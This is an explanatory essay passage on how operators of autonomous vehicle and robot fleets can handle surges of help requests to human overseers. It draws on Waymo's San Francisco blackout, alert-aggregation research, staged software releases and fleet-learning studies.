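Engineers who run large computer systems deal with a similar problem. Monitoring software alerts them when something looks wrong, and because the parts of a system depend on one another, one fault can set off alerts in many places. *Characterizing and Mitigating Anti-patterns of Alerts in Industrial Cloud Systems* (2022) describes a morning when Huawei's cloud service produced 2,751 alerts in five hours, including repeated alerts from the same monitoring rule.

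Repeats are easy to merge, but one fault can also look different to different customers. *A Roadmap towards Intelligent Operations for Reliable Cloud Computing Systems* (2023) therefore uses the provider's own alerts as well as customers' descriptions. Its software links related alerts to one another, then links each support request to the matching alerts. It groups requests that trace back to the same incident, so support staff can send one notice to everyone affected. A car fleet operator could similarly group requests about dark traffic signals that come from an outage area on the power company's map.

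The table shows how grouping would affect the hypothetical fleet, which has 20 spare overseers. It assumes that one overseer spends five minutes on the shared answer, because the answer has to suit hundreds of copies, and that the remaining requests take a minute each.

| Share of the 800 requests that the software groups | Requests left to answer one by one | Time to clear them | Total waiting time, including the wait for the shared answer |
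|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 40 minutes | 267 hours |
| 50% | 400 | 20 minutes | 100 hours |
| 90% | 80 | 4 minutes | 63 hours |
| 95% | 40 | 2 minutes | 64 hours |

Beyond 90%, better grouping does not shorten the wait, because nearly all of the wait is for the shared answer. Giving that answer in two minutes instead of five would help much more.

*AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) reports a 94.8% reduction in alerts at a large internet company, where most systems sent at least 200 alerts a minute. The filter adds an artificial alert that fires every minute, then removes real alerts that keep appearing alongside it. Those are probably background noise, since they come whether or not anything is wrong. A language model then summarizes the remaining alerts for the engineers. This result is weak evidence of how many help requests an operator could merge, because much of what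 the filter removes needed no answer, whereas each of the 800 copies needs one.

Grouping is also least reliable for new problems. *Knowledge-aware Alert Aggregation in Large-scale Cloud Systems* (2024) notes that methods trained on past alerts may be inaccurate for rare or unseen ones, and proposes also giving a language model the engineers' written procedures. Without such help, a model can make serious errors. In one incident in *From Alert Floods to Precedence Forests* (2026), a language model that received the raw alerts named an unrelated storage feature as the cause at seven checkpoints in the days before the failure. In another, it invented a false explanation. Those tests were hard because the model had to find the fault before the outage began, and the paper was comparing the model with the paper's own method. But when an unfamiliar situation causes a surge, there is also no history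 to learn from.

If the software groups cases that differ, some of them get the wrong answer. During the San Francisco outage, police officers directed traffic at some of the dark intersections. The answer "Treat it as a four-way stop" is right only where no officer is directing traffic. If 5% of the 800 cars faced an officer, the shared answer would be wrong for 40 of them.

The shared answer may also be wrong for everyone. Suppose overseers answer 1% of questions incorrectly. If they answer 800 requests separately, about eight copies get a wrong answer. With one shared answer, the average is still eight, but there is a 1% chance that all 800 copies get a wrong answer at once. Asking three people and taking the majority cuts that chance to about 0.03%, and three answers are still far less work than 800. This works only if the three make mistakes independently, and they may not if they all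 look at the same misleading picture.

An operator that sends one answer to hundreds of cars shouldn't count on the cars to catch a mistake. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transportation safety agency, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus on January 12, 2026, and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied that it was not, and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Waymo says its cars can reject an assistant's advice, but the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites this incident as a reason to doubt that they reliably do. An operator could send the answer to a few cars first and watch what they do, though the others would wait longer.

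### Telling the fleet in advance

Waymo has gone further and tried to make many requests unnecessary. According to its December 2025 account of the outage, the company introduced confirmation checks at dark signals out of caution, early in its deployment. The checks had worked in smaller outages, and Waymo was adapting them to a larger fleet. By the end of January, it had a system for marking a region as blacked out and alerting the cars there, so that they send fewer requests. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that Waymo's Chinmay Jain told a city hearing on March 2 that when cars meet dark lights in a regional outage, they "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance".

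Waymo's new alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals should also help, because a surge is easier to notice when requests of one type are counted separately. The hypothetical fleet makes about 50 requests a minute, with a standard deviation of 7, so 20 extra requests in a minute could almost be due to chance. The same 20 would be unmistakable in a count of dark-signal requests alone if there were normally only one a minute.

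A message to the fleet is of little use unless it prevents a large share of the requests. In the version of the surge where 800 affected copies each ask for help every six minutes, they make 133 requests a minute and the other copies make 37. The 70 overseers can keep up only if the message prevents at least three-quarters of the requests from the affected copies. If it prevents half, 103 requests a minute still arrive and the backlog grows, but more slowly.

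Without Waymo's request rates, outsiders can't tell how close its system comes to this. The system also works only for types of events that someone has foreseen. For example, a blackout marker doesn't help cars stuck in a crowd after a fireworks show. Cars also need a connection to receive the message, and they may lose it in the same event. An operator can reduce this risk by storing instructions in the car beforehand, so that a car with no connection treats the area as blacked out if it sees several dark signals in a row.

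### Releasing updates in stages

When an update causes the surge, the operator controls the timing. It can install the new version on 1% of the copies, compare their rate of help requests with that of the other 99%, and continue only if the rates are similar.

Suppose an update makes each copy ask for help 4.6 times as often, as in the earlier example of a slightly lower threshold. If all 3,000 copies receive it at once, requests jump from 50 a minute to 230, more than three times what 70 overseers can answer. If only 30 copies receive it, their requests rise from 30 an hour to 138, which brings the total to about 52 a minute, and nobody waits noticeably longer.

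Smaller increases take longer to detect. The table gives the time until the extra requests from 30 copies reach about three standard deviations of the usual random variation.

| Request rate after the update, compared with before | Requests a minute if every copy has the update | Time for a 1% release to reveal the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 55 | 30 hours |
| 1.38 times | 69 | 2 hours |
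| 2.2 times | 110 | 12 minutes |
| 4.6 times | 230 | a few minutes |

These times assume that request counts follow a Poisson distribution. If the counts have a dispersion ratio of 4, detection takes about four times as long. Comparing the two groups over the same hours removes some of that extra variation, because a storm or a busy evening affects both.

The operator has to watch requests per copy, because waiting times barely change until late in the release. If updated copies send 38% more requests, about 3% of requests wait once a quarter of the copies have the update, 13% once half do, and 86% after the full release. If updated copies send 4.6 times as many requests, the overseers reach their limit when only 11% of the fleet has the new version. Going straight from 1% to 25% would then cause a surge that a pause at 1% would have prevented.

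Computer systems have similar tipping points. *A Topology-Aware, Memory-Centric Architecture that Separates Root-Cause Derivation from Root-Cause Explanation* (2026) describes an outage at the messaging company Slack on February 22, 2022, when a routine configuration rollout passed such a point at peak traffic and one failure led to others. A rollout stage that seems safe when traffic is low may cause failures when traffic is high.

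A 1% release also can't reveal a problem in a situation that none of the 30 copies encounters. If an update makes cars ask for help more often at traffic signals that have lost power, the trial will look fine until there is an outage, and by then every car may have the new version. Replaying recorded outages in simulation would be a better way to find such a problem.

Releasing an update in stages prolongs the danger when the update is a safety fix. While 1% of cars try out a fix for how they pass school buses, the other 99% still have the fault. The delay hardly matters for an ordinary update, and staging can greatly limit the damage if the update is faulty. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty file to 1% of computers first and waited the 78 minutes it took to withdraw it, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

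### Spreading and ranking requests

Some requests can wait. If the 800 copies hold theirs back and send 20 a minute, the spare overseers can answer each one as it arrives, and ordinary requests are not delayed. The overseers still need 40 minutes, and the total waiting time is still 267 hours, but only the 800 requests wait, for an average of 20 minutes each. If the overseers instead answered all requests in order of arrival, 2,800 would wait an average of nearly six minutes each.

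Spreading therefore helps if the surge requests are less urgent than the ordinary ones. It suits software agents better than cars. In the earlier login-page example, answering 400 agents without delay would have taken about 240 people. If each agent waits a random time of up to an hour before asking, about 20 people are busy on average. Better still, the team can answer the first few agents and send the answer to the rest before they ask. Waymo used a kind of spreading when it suspended its service during the outage. It directed its cars to pull over and park so that it could bring them back to its depots in waves.

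Ranking puts the most urgent requests first. Suppose 80 of the 800 cars are blocking traffic or an emergency crew. If the overseers take those first, they reach the last one after little more than a minute, and the average wait for these 80 falls from nearly six minutes to about 35 seconds. The other requests wait slightly longer. If every answer takes the same time, ranking doesn't shorten the total wait, but accurate ranking makes the surge much less harmful.

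Requests are hard to rank correctly when robotaxis block one another, and Smith argues that this is especially true for a system that treats each car as independent. Waymo told the city's supervisors in March that it was creating a triage-type system for prioritizing operational problems, according to SFCTA. That is a sensible response to this criticism, but SFCTA doesn't say whether the system also ranks requests from cars or accounts for which cars are blocking others.

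### A safe way to wait

A long queue does less harm if the copies in it can wait safely. Driverless-vehicle companies call a safe stopped state, typically at the side of the road, a "minimal risk condition". Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Markey that a truck's safety should not depend on whether a remote specialist responds, and that if nobody does, the truck should perform a safe maneuver by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

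On the night of the outage, some of Waymo's cars stayed at dark intersections until an assistant answered. Smith objects that a car has not reached a safe state if it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not. For several years he has urged the engineering body that defines levels of driving automation to set a minimum standard for a safe state. He thinks such a car arguably belongs in level 3, where a person must be ready to take over, rather than level 4, where the system is supposed to reach safety on its own.

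Events that night support him, since stopped Waymo cars held up an ambulance and got in the way of firefighters. Waiting can also create a new problem. During the gridlock of July 4, 2026, some of Waymo's cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*).

Pulling over isn't always possible either. The curb may be full, or the car may be unsure about the maneuver itself. The Senator's office notes that the companies' answers assume a car can reach a safe spot without guidance. Software agents can't always stop safely either. An agent writing a report can save its work and stop anywhere, but one that has moved half of a company's customer records to a new database may leave both copies unusable if it stops there. An agent doing this kind of task needs to ask before it starts, or be able to undo what it has done.

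Safe waiting also affects how many overseers are worth having. In the cost example of the previous section, an unanswered request cost $200, and a reserve paid for itself if surges lasted more than about 22 hours a year. If safe waiting reduces that cost to $20, the break-even point rises to about 220 hours. An operator may reasonably keep no reserve if its vehicles can all park themselves, but this reasoning doesn't apply if they stop in the road.

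### Learning from answers

An answer is most valuable if it also prevents the next request. In *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022), 100 simulated robots share 10 supervisors and run the same policy, the program that chooses their actions. When a supervisor takes over a robot, the supervisor's actions are added to a shared set of training examples, and every robot receives the updated policy.

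Hoque and colleagues found that the robots' success per unit of human effort depends heavily on which robots the supervisors help. Their best method gives priority to robots that are stuck, then to those that are most uncertain, then to those most likely to get stuck. It achieved up to 8.8 times as much success per unit of effort as the methods they compared it with. Early in training, though, it leaves stuck robots waiting, because demonstrations for the others teach the policy more. Leaving a robot stuck is reasonable in a simulator, but not when the robot is a car in an intersection.

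The supervisors in those simulations were computer programs. In a test with four real robot arms and two people, the advantage was small. Hoque and colleagues suggest this is partly because people choose arbitrarily between equally good actions, which makes the robot uncertain in places where it needs no help. They also assumed that all supervisors behave alike and that the robots are independent. A follow-up, *IIFL* (2023), drops the assumption about supervisors, but the assumption of independence matters more for surges.

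*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) tested a queueing system on real robots. A robot that detects its own failure joins the queue, and an idle operator takes the earliest request. After two rounds of retraining on the operators' corrections, the share of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for an older method that needs constant supervision. The share had started higher under the new system, however, because people also had to help restore the scene after a failure.

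*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a method that removes most of the human teaching. When one of the 96 robots fails, the software finds moments in other robots' successful attempts that resemble the last few seconds before the failure, and trains the shared policy more heavily on what those robots did. On a phone-packaging task, success rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, which made failures about 12 times less common. People still judged each attempt and reset the scene, and human experts had trained the policy the robots started from. The result is strong evidence that a fleet can stop needing help with a task it repeats thousands of times. It is much weaker evidence about situations that no robot in the fleet has ever handled well, because there would be no successes to copy.

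Human answers are also imperfect training data. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot, and only 51.8% to 69.9% of their corrections were better than the robot's own action. *Q-OIL* therefore treats corrections as hints rather than instructions. If a fleet copied every answer into its shared policy, every robot would repeat one person's mistake.

Robots can also learn which requests are worth making. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), Jiang, Paris and colleagues trained a robot on records of past interventions to ask when help is likely to be useful. This reduced unnecessary alerts and supported novices better without making experts perform worse. The robot in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) asks for a quick clarification first, and asks a person to take over only when none of its possible actions would work. Shorter requests reduce the work in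 a surge even if their number stays the same. If 600 of the 800 requests took ten seconds each instead of a minute, the spare overseers would clear the backlog in 15 minutes instead of 40.

Learning usually comes too late for the first surge of its kind, because retraining takes longer than the surge lasts. It can also make a later surge worse if the operator cuts staff to save money. Suppose learning reduces the hypothetical fleet's ordinary load from 50 to 40. With 70 overseers still on duty, 30 are spare and a surge of 800 clears in 27 minutes. If the operator cuts the staff in proportion, to 56, only 16 are spare and the surge takes 50 minutes.

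### Fewer requests and fewer checks

When cars request help less often, they make more decisions that nobody checks. If the operator reduces requests by setting the cars to proceed more readily without help, it eliminates some needless requests and perhaps some necessary ones.

Waymo said in its January filing that its cars can confidently recognize inactive traffic signals in most contexts, and that they did so in the vast majority of situations on the day of the outage. The company did not think the outage raised any safety or reliability issue that the state needed to address in its rulemaking.

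Koopman, speaking to Fortune, blamed the way Waymo managed the surge. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Axios that the event was "not an edge case", since "California loses power all the time." She wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and require backup for them, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Koopman wants regulators to demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. Both favor extra permits for large fleets. Smith and the law professor Matthew Wansley had earlier called for emergency plans that cover overwhelmed assistants, lost communications and blocked roads together.

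These views are compatible with Waymo's remedies, which address one cause of one surge, while the critics are asking about the next surge. In an earthquake, a message that the signals are dark would prevent some requests, but cars would also meet debris and damaged roads, and the network might be down. Waymo's change is well worth making, but it doesn't answer Koopman's question.

Human checks make a fleet safer only if people correct more mistakes than they add. In the Austin case, the car had already stopped for the school bus, and the person's answer sent it past. Suppose cars make 10,000 requests and would have been wrong in 20 cases on their own. If overseers catch 18 of those but answer 0.3% of the rest wrongly, mistakes rise from 20 to 32. If the cars would have been wrong in 200 cases and overseers catch 180, with the same error rate on the rest, mistakes fall from 200 to 49. An operator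 should therefore drop the first kind of request and keep the second, after allowing for how much harm each mistake would do. Waymo hasn't published the figures needed to tell which kind its dark-signal confirmations were.

A car also has to recognize that it needs help. In one of the tests by Yu and colleagues, in which a robot hung a mug on a holder, the detector missed about 22% of failures and raised false alarms in about 18% of successful attempts. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more failures. Fixing a shared fault afterward can also take more than one attempt. Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that a recall in December 2025 did not fully solve the school bus problem. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November 2026, partly because they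 had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. A driverless car that is more decisive at dark intersections needs to be good at recognizing those signals.

Reviewing decisions afterward keeps a check on them without creating a queue. If the hypothetical fleet made 7,000 decisions at dark signals without asking, its 20 spare overseers could review all the recordings in about six hours, at a minute each. The review would come too late to stop a car from crossing in front of a fire engine, but it could reveal a pattern of mistakes before the next outage.
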